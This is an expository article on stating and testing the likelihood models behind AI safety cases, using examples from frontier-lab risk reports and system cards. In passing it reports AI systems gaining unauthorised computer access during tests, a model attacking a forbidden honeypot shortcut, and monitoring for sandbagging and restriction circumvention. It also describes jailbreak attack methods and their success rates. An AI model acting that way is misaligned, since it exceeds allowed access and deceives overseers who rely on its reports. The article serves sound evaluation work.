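# Finding, testing and stating the likelihood assumptions in AI safety cases

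## What a likelihood model is and why a safety case needs one

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers and regulators have used safety cases for decades in industries where a failure can kill people. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) have recently begun to publish safety cases, or risk reports that resemble them.

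*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layout of a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, for example that a system cannot carry out some harmful task. Evidence, such as test results or field data, establishes facts that bear on the claim. The argument is the rule that links the evidence to the claim. When the evidence is a set of test results, the argument must include a likelihood model, which is an account of how probable those results would be if the system were dangerous and how probable they would be if it were safe. Published AI safety cases seldom state their likelihood model, although the conclusion can depend on it.

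### From nuclear plants to frontier AI

The United Kingdom formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Car makers, healthcare bodies and the people responsible for high-rise buildings later adopted it. In March 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues published an early framework for AI, *Safety Cases*, which sorted the possible arguments by what they rest on: the system's inability to cause a catastrophe, the strength of the controls around it, its trustworthiness, or deference to other AI systems that people have reason to trust. That October, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) said that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in the same year.

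An aircraft engine's safety case draws much of its strength from design decisions, and Feakins and colleagues stress that engineers do not call a plane safe just because it didn't crash in testing. AI developers have less design knowledge to draw on. They train a system on a very large body of data and then find out what it can do, so the reasoning shifts, as Lee and colleagues put it, toward induction and statistical inference. Feakins and colleagues think current AI cases lean too far this way. They say too many cases argue that a system is safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it at release, and they want evidence from the system's whole life instead. That criticism seems fair, but until developers can supply such evidence, test results will be most of the evidence in an AI safety case, and every test result needs a likelihood model before it can support a safety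 claim.

Several organisations now publish documents of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment (the danger that a system pursues aims its developer did not intend), automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviews such reports from outside, and its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) links to a risk report of METR's own. Google DeepMind has made safety cases part of its safety framework. OpenAI is more tentative. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

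OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. It describes overlapping protections (alignment of the system, sandboxing, safeguards that block dangerous requests, and monitoring) across three stages, from research through internal use to public release. A system must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Part of the pressure to publish comes from law. OpenAI (2026) issued a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices match California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

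### From a test result to a change in odds

A likelihood model is an assumed rule that gives the probability of each possible test result for each possible state of the system. Here "model" means a statistical model, and "system" means the AI under test. In the simplest version, the system is either dangerous or acceptable, and the rule gives each result two probabilities, one if the system is dangerous and one if it is acceptable.

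Those two probabilities determine how far a result should move a reviewer's opinion. The prior odds are the reviewer's odds, before seeing the result, that the system is dangerous rather than acceptable. The posterior odds are the same odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the system is dangerous, divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. Bayes' rule connects them:

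posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reviewer starts at even odds that a system is dangerous, then sees a result that a dangerous system would produce a quarter as often as an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio is 1/4, so the posterior odds are 1 to 4, or a 20% chance that the system is dangerous. A reviewer who started at 4 to 1 in favor of dangerous would end at even odds. The two reviewers still disagree about the system, but they can agree on how much the result should shift the odds, which is a good reason for a safety case to report the ratio separately from anyone's prior.

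When the ratio is close to 1, the result provides almost no evidence, however impressive it looks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) illustrates this with red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its failures. If a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure lowers the odds of danger by a factor of nine. If it would succeed against 90% of both, its failure leaves the odds unchanged. The success rate against dangerous systems is the same in both cases, so a report also needs to give the rate against acceptable ones.

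Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited a survey about how people used its model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the survey gave "little evidence about the level of overall risk". METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. In terms of odds, METR thought the answers could have looked much the same whether the risk was high or low.

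Kaur also notes that a harm rate depends on the system and on the procedure used to elicit harmful answers, the rule for scoring them, the threat the testers have in mind and how they choose their samples. Changing any of these changes the rate, even when the system stays the same. A likelihood model therefore has to specify what counts as one trial, what counts as a failure, how the trials relate to one another, and which failure rates count as dangerous and which as acceptable.

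### The same 300 tests under two models

A developer runs 300 tests on a system and gets no harmful answers. If a system counts as dangerous when its true failure rate on such tests is 1%, how likely would a dangerous system be to pass all 300 tests?

If the tests are independent, so that at a given failure rate the outcome of one does not change the probabilities for another, each has a 99% chance of passing. The chance that all 300 pass is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. A dangerous system would rarely produce this record. (The 5% level is a common bar, and Kaur calculates that 299 tests are enough to reach it at a 1% rate.)

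Now suppose that the 300 tests are 30 prompts, each run ten times, and that the ten outcomes for any one prompt are always identical. The last nine runs of each prompt add no information, so the chance that a dangerous system produces a clean record is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 74%. The developer's log has 300 entries and no failures in both cases, and only the likelihood model has changed.

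To get a likelihood ratio, the reviewer also needs a failure rate for the acceptable state. The table uses 0.5%, half the dangerous rate.

| | 300 independent tests | 30 prompts with ten identical outcomes each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no failures at a 1% rate | 4.9% | 74% |
| Chance of no failures at a 0.5% rate | 22% | 86% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Chance that the system is dangerous, from even prior odds | 18% | 46% |

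If the tests are independent, the clean record lowers a reviewer's probability that the system is unacceptable from 50% to 18%. With repeated prompts, it lowers that probability only to 46%. If "acceptable" instead means one failure in 10,000, the final figures become about 5% and 43%, because an acceptable system would then almost never fail, so the clean record better distinguishes it from an unacceptable one. Most real test sets probably fall somewhere between the two columns, but a safety case that reports "0 failures in 300 tests" gives its reader no way to tell where.

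### What a confidence interval leaves out

Many evaluation reports attach a confidence interval to their results, and it is tempting to treat the interval as covering all the doubt. It covers one kind. Nuclear risk assessors distinguish three, and the distinction carries over to AI:

- Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the value of a number inside a model whose form the assessor accepts. In the example, the number is the system's failure rate.
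- Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the form of the model is right. Whether the 300 outcomes are independent is a question of this kind.
- Completeness uncertainty is doubt about risks that the analysis left out. If all 300 tests are single questions, they give no information about failures that appear only in the course of a long conversation.

An analyst who computes a confidence interval assumes a likelihood model. With no failures in 300 tests, assumed independent, the usual 95% calculation puts the failure rate below about 1%. If those tests provide only as much information as 30 independent ones, the limit rises to about 9.5%. The first calculation takes independence as given, so its interval does not widen to allow for the possibility that the second calculation is correct.

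Collecting more data of the same sort makes the problem worse. If the developer runs each of the 30 prompts a hundred times and the outcomes still never vary, the log grows to 3,000 entries and the calculated limit falls to about 0.1%. Nobody has learned anything new about the system, and the limit still depends on an assumption that no one has checked.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, make a related distinction between a probability inside a claim and confidence in the argument for that claim. They compare it to weather forecasting. If a forecaster predicts sun and one in twenty such forecasts has turned out wrong, the resulting 95% describes the forecasting process and is separate from what is forecast for tomorrow. A confidence interval on a failure rate is part of the claim, just as tomorrow's weather is part of the forecast.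 How often such calculations have proved right is a separate question, and frontier AI has little track record for answering it.

### Six forms that hide the model

Likelihood models go unstated because the usual ways of reporting evidence have no place for them, and rarely because authors mean to conceal them. The forms of reporting to look for are a pass rate, a clean result, a detection rate, a capability threshold, a product of probabilities and a verbal grade.

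A pass rate, such as "the system refused 99.7% of harmful requests", depends on what the testers counted as one request, whether the requests were independent, and how well the scorer distinguished refusals from harmful answers.

The strength of a clean result depends on how likely the search was to find a problem if one existed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of relevant transcripts, including one that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter passed 9.2 million of these to Claude for review, and the scan found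 the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is useful evidence that the scan works, but all four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner, and the scan may do less well on other types of incident. The clean result therefore rests on the assumption that the scan would detect those types about as well.

A detection rate usually rests on the hidden assumption that future problems will resemble the ones in the test. In July 2026 OpenAI described checking a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But OpenAI already knew about these cases, and problems that have so far escaped notice may be harder to catch.

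A detection rate also needs to be reported with a false-alarm rate. *Agentic Security* (2026) applies Bayes' rule to a scorer that flags successful attacks. The odds that a flag is genuine equal the odds that an attempt succeeds, multiplied by the scorer's detection rate and divided by its false-alarm rate. If a scorer flags 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless answers, and one attempt in a hundred succeeds, only about 3% of its flags are genuine.

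A capability threshold reduces many test scores to a yes or no. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, reports that the company's Astra model met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Any such verdict depends on an assumption about how a system just below the threshold would have scored on the same tests. People with good access to the evidence can disagree about that. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post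 about the report, Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area had saturated. When systems on both sides of a threshold score near the maximum, the likelihood ratio of a high score is close to 1.

Some cases assign a probability to each part of the argument and multiply them. Barrett and colleagues tried this on a seven-part fragment of a case about cyber misuse, and found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% in every part. Multiplication is correct only if the doubts about the parts are independent. With 95% confidence in each of the seven parts, the product is about 70%, but the correct figure is 95% if all seven doubts come from the same possible mistake, and 65% if no two of the doubts can be true together.

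Verbal grades leave the most assumptions unstated. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk from misaligned autonomous actions "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had raised its grade for misalignment from "very low" to "low". To follow that change, a reader needs a probability range for each phrase and the likelihood ratio of the evidence that arrived in between. Anthropic also supports a claim that one form of hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" with narrower claims that it grades "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that step needs a rule for combining them. Outside reviewers may have only the document to work from. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal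 version of the report, so the reviewers could test only the assumptions Anthropic had written into it.

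## Write down the model behind a pass rate

The binomial model gives the probability of seeing a certain number of failures in a fixed number of independent trials that all have the same chance of failing. It lies behind most pass rates, whether or not the report mentions it. A reviewer can write it down after settling six facts about the test. Take a system that gives no harmful answers to the 520 requests in AdvBench, a public set of harmful prompts. The reviewer needs to know:

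1. The event, meaning what the scorer counts as a failure. A "harmful answer" could be any answer that complies with the request, or only one that would help somebody do damage. A scorer that also flags borderline answers will report more failures.
2. The trial. It could be a prompt, a response, a conversation or a whole red-team campaign.
3. The sampling rule, meaning how the testers chose their prompts and from what population. Prompts that testers kept because they defeated an earlier system give a failure rate for prompts of that kind.
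4. The stopping rule, meaning what made the testers stop.
5. The number of failures, as a whole number.
6. The denominator, which is the number of trials in the same unit as the failures. The report should also state what happened to runs that crashed. *PACE* (2026), a paper on restricting what tool-using AI agents can do, reports technical failures such as timeouts as a separate rate, and moves a result out of its main table if they exceed 5% of runs.

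If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of exactly k failures in n trials is:

P(k failures) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The last two terms give the probability of k failures and n − k passes in one particular order, and the term in square brackets is the number of possible orders. When k is zero, the expression reduces to (1 − p)^n, which is the calculation used in the 300-test example above.

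The model can hold even when some prompts are harder than others. If the testers draw prompts independently and at random from a large population and take one response to each, p is the average failure rate over that population. Dependence between trials invalidates the model and needs a separate check.

The stopping rule is the easiest item to leave out of a report. Suppose a developer tests in batches of 100, adjusts the system after any failure and then runs a fresh batch, up to five times. If the adjustments have no effect, a system with a 1% failure rate has a 37% chance of passing any one batch, but a 90% chance of passing at least one of the five. A system with a 0.1% failure rate is almost certain to pass at least one. The likelihood ratio of "the final batch was clean", for a 1% failure rate against 0.1%, is therefore about 0.9, compared with 0.4 for a single planned batch. A developer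 can remove most of this problem by publishing the counts from every batch, because the reviewer can then calculate the ratio from the full record.

### The upper limit from a clean result

Zero failures do not mean a failure rate of zero. The usual way to express what remains possible is an upper confidence limit, which Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive for small medical trials. They look for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% probability:

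(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 520, the limit is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 requests. If the failure rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures in 520 requests would be less than 5%.

The limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. For 520 trials, this "rule of three" gives 0.58%, which is nearly the same answer. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors' attention in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons who were reporting series of endoscopic operations without a death.

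The Clopper-Pearson interval (1934) extends the exact calculation to any number of failures. After k failures, its one-sided 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which the same test would produce k or fewer failures 5% of the time. With 520 trials, one failure raises the limit from 0.57% to 0.91%. Reports should specify whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% in each tail, so its upper limit for 520 trials with no failures is 0.71%.

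Researchers can also use the same equation to plan how many trials to run. Carter and Woolson give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at a common starting dose. If seven patients take a protective treatment alongside it and none loses hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%.

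Using an upper limit as an estimate of the failure rate can lead to bad decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), warns that 95% limits adopted out of caution may backfire in later calculations. Suppose a company can keep an old system with a known failure rate of 0.3% or replace it with a new one that passed all 520 tests. If it uses the 95% upper limit of 0.57% as the new system's failure rate, it will keep the old one. But a reviewer who considered every failure rate equally likely before the tests would now expect a rate of about 0.19%, so replacing the old system would reduce the expected harm. Another standard "neutral" starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 0.10%. Winkler and colleagues note that such priors can conflict, and they recommend stating what is known about the rate and using the whole range of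 uncertainty.

Drug regulators face a similar problem when a side effect turns up only after a drug is on sale. Their guidance favours using 3/n from the earlier trials to assign the effect a frequency. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, points out that this can make an effect not seen in the trials look more common than it is.

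### How far a clean result shifts the odds

An upper limit does not compare a dangerous system with an acceptable one, as a likelihood ratio does. Let p1 be the failure rate if the system is dangerous and p0 the rate if it is acceptable. Dividing the two chances of a clean run gives the formula that Kaur uses:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p1) / (1 − p0)]^n

Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the dangerous rate because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. The table applies this to 520 clean trials.

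| Failure rate if dangerous | Chance of a clean run if dangerous | Chance of a clean run if acceptable | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the system is dangerous, from even prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 59% | 77% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 0.97 | 49% |

At a 1% harm rate, the clean run is strong evidence and cuts the odds of danger by a factor of about 14, but at 0.01% it barely changes them. The difference comes from how many failures to expect in 520 trials. A system with a 1% rate would fail about five times on average, so a clean run is surprising. A system with a 0.01% rate would fail 0.05 times on average, so dangerous and safe systems would both nearly always pass. For small rates, the likelihood ratio depends almost entirely on the gap between their expected numbers of failures.

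The formula also extends to a run with failures. With k failures, the likelihood ratio is:

(p1 / p0)^k × [(1 − p1) / (1 − p0)]^(n − k)

One harmful answer in 520 trials can count for or against a system, depending on the candidate failure rates. If a dangerous system fails 1% of the time and a safe one 0.5%, one failure lowers the odds of danger by a factor of nearly seven, because a dangerous system would probably have failed more often. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result raises the odds of danger by about half. Kaur treats whether a system can produce the harmful output at all as a separate question. A single reproduced failure comes close to settling that question, but a clean run is very little evidence about it.

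### The result depends on the two rates chosen

The test data don't determine p1 and p0, and changing them can change the conclusion a great deal. With the dangerous rate held at 1% and the same 520 clean trials, an acceptable rate of 0.9% means the clean run lowers the odds of danger by a factor of only 1.7. The factor is about 14 if the acceptable rate is 0.5%, and about 110 if it is 0.1%. If an acceptable system never fails, the factor is 186, the most this clean run can provide against a dangerous rate of 1%. A developer could therefore get a strong result by picking a very low acceptable rate after the test.

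That method does not work for rare harms. If the dangerous rate is 0.01%, even comparing it with a system that never fails gives a factor of only 1.05.

A test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's published account of the model's abilities and safety tests, shows how one clean result can be strong evidence on one question and weak evidence on another. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking exercises and planted a honeypot, a forbidden shortcut to a prize hidden in the surrounding test equipment. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. If Astra behaved like Sol and the runs were independent, the chance of even ten clean runs in a row would be about 1 in 3,000. The result is therefore strong evidence that Astra differs from Sol in this setting. But even several hundred clean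 runs would barely help distinguish a system that attacks once in 10,000 attempts from one that never attacks. OpenAI cautions that the result does not show Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

A reviewer should ask the developer to fix both rates before the test and give a reason for each. The dangerous rate can be based on expected use. A service that handles a million relevant requests a day at a failure rate of 0.01% will produce about 100 failures a day, and somebody has to decide whether that is tolerable. The acceptable rate should be one at which the developer would be content to release the system. Many real systems will have failure rates between these two, so recalculating the ratio for several pairs of rates is worthwhile. If the safety case holds for only one pair, the developer should state that in the case.

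### How much evidence is enough

The required likelihood ratio depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Releasing a dangerous system has one cost, and delaying an acceptable one has another. Let L be the first cost divided by the second. Release is the cheaper choice, on average, when the probability that the system is dangerous, multiplied by L, is no larger than the probability that it is acceptable. In terms of odds, that means posterior odds of danger of at most 1/L. Kaur's threshold then follows from Bayes' rule:

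likelihood ratio needed ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds of danger)

A regulator who thinks an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts at even odds that the system is unsafe, needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or lower. If earlier evidence had already lowered those odds to 1 to 10, a ratio of 0.1 would be enough. The clean run of 520 trials, with candidate rates of 1% and 0.5%, meets the second requirement but not the first.

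Kaur turns these thresholds into the number of clean, roughly independent trials required, again with the acceptable rate at half the dangerous one:

| Failure rate if dangerous | To halve the odds of danger | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

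Moving down the table increases the number of trials much more than moving across it. Requiring ten times as much evidence adds a fixed number of trials (about 460 at a 1% rate), because the number needed grows with the logarithm of L. A harm that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many trials. The most serious harms tend to be rare and to call for stronger evidence, so they need the most trials.

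Kaur assumes that a developer can manage at most 100,000 independent trials. If so, a run with no failures cannot halve the odds of danger once the harm rate falls below about 1 in 72,000, and Kaur advises developers to rely on other kinds of evidence for such rates. This limit is a judgement about cost, and automated testing may raise it. Developers can already run 100,000 prompts easily, but it is hard to find 100,000 that are close to independent, and a bigger computing budget does not solve that problem.

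### A rate per prompt is not a rate per response

Kaur examines a passage in Anthropic's July 2023 model card for Claude 2 where the count and the responses are in different units. Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts and found four cases where its response scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. If each prompt is one trial, the rate is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

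But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Users receive responses, so a claim about harm in use needs the rate per response, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. If a prompt counted as a failure whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, the four prompts could have produced between four and 20 harmful responses. The rate per response would be between 0.24% and 1.2%, before allowing for sampling error. A different counting rule would give different limits.

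Dividing four by 1,640 to get 0.24% would be wrong, because the four are prompts and the 1,640 are responses. A reviewer also cannot treat the responses as independent, because, according to the card, one of the flagged prompts disrupted the system in about half of its sampled responses, far above the average rate. Anthropic could have fixed the disclosure just by publishing the number of harmful responses for each of the 328 prompts.

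### Why attack success rates may not be comparable

Differences in the trial and the event are most harmful when people compare systems. The attack success rate is the usual measure in red-teaming, and safety cases use it to argue that a new system is more robust than an old one or that a safeguard works. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons are legitimate only if both rates estimate quantities worth comparing and both tests measure those quantities accurately.

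Their main example comes from a published comparison of two attacks on Meta's Llama 2. Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings that control how the system picks its words, had a reported success rate of 89%. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which searches for a string of text to add to the request, had a rate of 31%. But Generation Exploitation had 392 chances per request (49 settings with eight responses each) and counted as successful if the response that looked most harmful was judged a success. Greedy Coordinate Gradient had a single response to its final prompt. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

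In their own tests, Chouldechova and colleagues then found that the success rate for single responses stayed near 20% across almost all the settings, so the settings mattered much less than the published figures suggested. They also took a separate set of 160 requests and sent each one 50 times with no attack added, at a setting that makes the output highly variable. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 sophisticated attacks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same system, though with a different scorer. Much of the success credited to clever attacks may have come from repeated sampling.

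The set of requests can also undermine a comparison, because a high success rate on requests that are not clearly harmful is poor evidence of danger. Some of the 160 "harmful" requests were harmless, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of ten requests in the political activities category.

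Scoring errors add a further problem, even when two teams use the same scorer. The expected attack success rate is:

detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the scorer is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The measured rates differ because the scorer makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. Detection rates of 90% and 76%, with false-alarm rates of 30% and 16% respectively, produce these figures. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which scorers often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harmful compliance but seldom made that mistake on other systems.

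A reviewer should compare two attack success rates only after checking that the requests, the number of attempts, the rule for combining attempts and the scorer's error rates all match. *PACE* does not pool attack success across benchmarks, because each benchmark defines success differently. Even a well-matched comparison needs a lot of data. By Kaur's calculation, a test with 520 prompts per system has only about a 23% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per system.

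### What recent system cards report

Kaur checked nine disclosures that developers published between 2023 and 2025, and only one result in them gave both an exact count and an exact denominator for a harm rate. Cards from 2026 are better in places, but a reviewer will still often have to reconstruct the model behind a pass rate.

In its Astra card, OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get past a system's refusals). It also says that many of its test conversations are deliberately difficult, so their error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. For one set of attacks by Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attack tools, OpenAI specifies that the rate is the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, averaged over scenarios. It reports 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

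The 8.5% covers repeated attempts, so the rate per attempt depends on how vulnerability varies across scenarios. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, the rate would be about 0.6% per attempt. If instead 8.5% of scenarios always failed and the others never did, it would be 8.5%. OpenAI plots the figures for one attempt and ten attempts in the same chart, which lets readers tell these two cases apart.

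Another of the card's tables, on unwanted actions in simulated workplaces, is harder to use because it gives several 0.0% entries for Astra without the number of runs. In the row for circumventing restrictions, with OpenAI's usual confirmation policy switched on, Sol scored 0.2% and Astra 0.0%. If these are simple proportions, Sol needed at least 400 runs to score 0.2% after rounding. If Astra had 400 runs and no failures, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 0.75%, well above Sol's measured rate, so this row alone would not show an improvement. With more than 2,000 runs, a printed 0.0% could include a failure. Counts such as "0 of 400" or "1 of 2,500" would distinguish these cases and take no more space.

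Anthropic's recent practice is also mixed. Its summary of tests on Claude Sonnet 5.5 describes a check for political bias that used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, so a reader can tell that each trial is a pair and that each topic supplied nine pairs on average. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that certain unwanted actions, aimed at completing the user's task, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is one output from the model, and a long task can involve many of them. If each carried an independent 0.01% risk, a task with 1,000 completions would have nearly a 10% chance of containing at least one such action. The rate per task could be much lower if the actions came in clusters, but a figure per completion doesn't show whether they did.

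Anthropic also reported that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) and no overtly malicious actions. To turn that into an upper limit on how often such behaviour occurs, a reviewer needs the number of completions monitored and the chance that the monitor would have caught it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of treatments, similarly recommends asking, for any report of zero events, how thorough the detection methods were and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long.

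## Check whether the trials are independent

The binomial model assumes that trials are independent, but in many test sets they are not. A developer may write hundreds of prompts from a few dozen templates, or sample the same prompt many times, and then count every response as a separate trial. If outcomes within each group tend to agree, a result with no failures provides less evidence than it would from the same number of independent trials, as in the 300-test example.

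Trials are not independent if something affects a whole group of them in a way that the overall failure rate does not describe. All the trials of a dangerous system also share its high failure rate, but this is not a problem because that rate is what the test is meant to measure.

### What makes outcomes move together

Shared templates are a common reason that trials are not independent. A system that has learned to refuse one wording of a dangerous request will probably refuse it again when the tester swaps in a different chemical. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark that repeats each word problem with new names and numbers. For the small model Qiu tested, differences between templates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in success. A score from 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7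 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Grouping by repository mattered much less in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, where it typically accounted for only about 3% of the variation.

Repeated sampling has a similar effect, because some prompts are harder than others and a repeat does not change the prompt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works out an example in which the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half. Repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds, and tripling the number of questions would cut it by that much. Agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) can be even more consistent. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025)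 found that models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt on most tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for agents, so a second attempt at one of those tasks adds almost no information.

Agent trials also share a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. If a broken tool stops the agent from finishing any harmful task, hundreds of clean results may reflect that one bug. The tester cannot detect this from the results alone, because every trial used the same scaffold. The tester has to rerun some of the tasks on a different one.

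Finally, a test usually runs on a single snapshot of the system, meaning one fixed set of trained weights. That is fine if the claim is about that snapshot, but if it is about the next version, or about whatever the same training method produces, thousands of responses amount to one trial. In *Sparse Binary Reward Degrades Agent Uncertainty Quantification in Multi-Seed Evaluation*, an agent trained with a simple pass-or-fail reward completed 36% of its tasks, but the same training method with a different random seed produced severely garbled output. The model was small and the training method crude, so frontier systems may vary less. Still, a developer who reuses results from an earlier snapshot needs some evidence that the new one behaves the same way.

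### An expert's hundred probes can be one trial

Suppose a red-teamer sends a system 100 messages, choosing each one based on the answers so far, and never gets a harmful response. Kaur counts this as one trial. The messages all depend on the red-teamer's skill and first ideas, and the chance that the fortieth succeeds depends on what the red-teamer learned from the first 39. The 100 failures may show only that one line of attack does not work. Kaur thinks counting such messages as separate trials is the most likely way for a developer to misuse the likelihood formula in its own favor.

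The result depends heavily on what counts as a trial. If five experts each send 100 messages without success, a developer could report "0 of 500" and calculate a 95% upper limit of 0.6%. If each expert's campaign counts as one trial, the result is 0 of 5 and the upper limit is 45%. The 0.6% is meant to limit the chance that a single message succeeds. The 45% limits the chance that a whole campaign succeeds, which is the figure the safety case needs if the threat is a determined attacker.

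Campaigns can still be strong evidence, because one campaign may distinguish dangerous systems from acceptable ones far better than one prompt does. In Kaur's earlier example, a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. That campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. Kaur made up these rates to show how the calculation works, and anyone making a real safety case would have to measure them.

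A campaign counts as a second trial only if it starts again from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Five colleagues who read each other's notes are not running separate trials. If a tester writes 100 messages in advance and sends them all regardless of the answers, the tester can count them as ordinary prompts, after allowing for any that resemble one another.

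### Correlation within groups

Statisticians call a group of related trials a cluster. The intra-cluster correlation, r, is the correlation between the outcomes of two trials from the same cluster. It is 0 if the trials are independent and 1 if their outcomes always match. For a test with an overall failure rate of p, it has a simple interpretation:

chance that a second trial in the cluster fails, given that the first did = p + r(1 − p)

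Even a correlation of r = 0.1 has a strong effect when failures are rare. With a failure rate of 1%, one failure raises the chance that another trial in the same cluster fails from 1% to 10.9%.

The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of the measured failure rate. With m trials in each cluster:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect. With r = 0.1 and ten trials per cluster, the design effect is 1.9, so the effective sample size is a little over half the number of trials. With 25 trials per cluster, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size is 29% of the number of trials.

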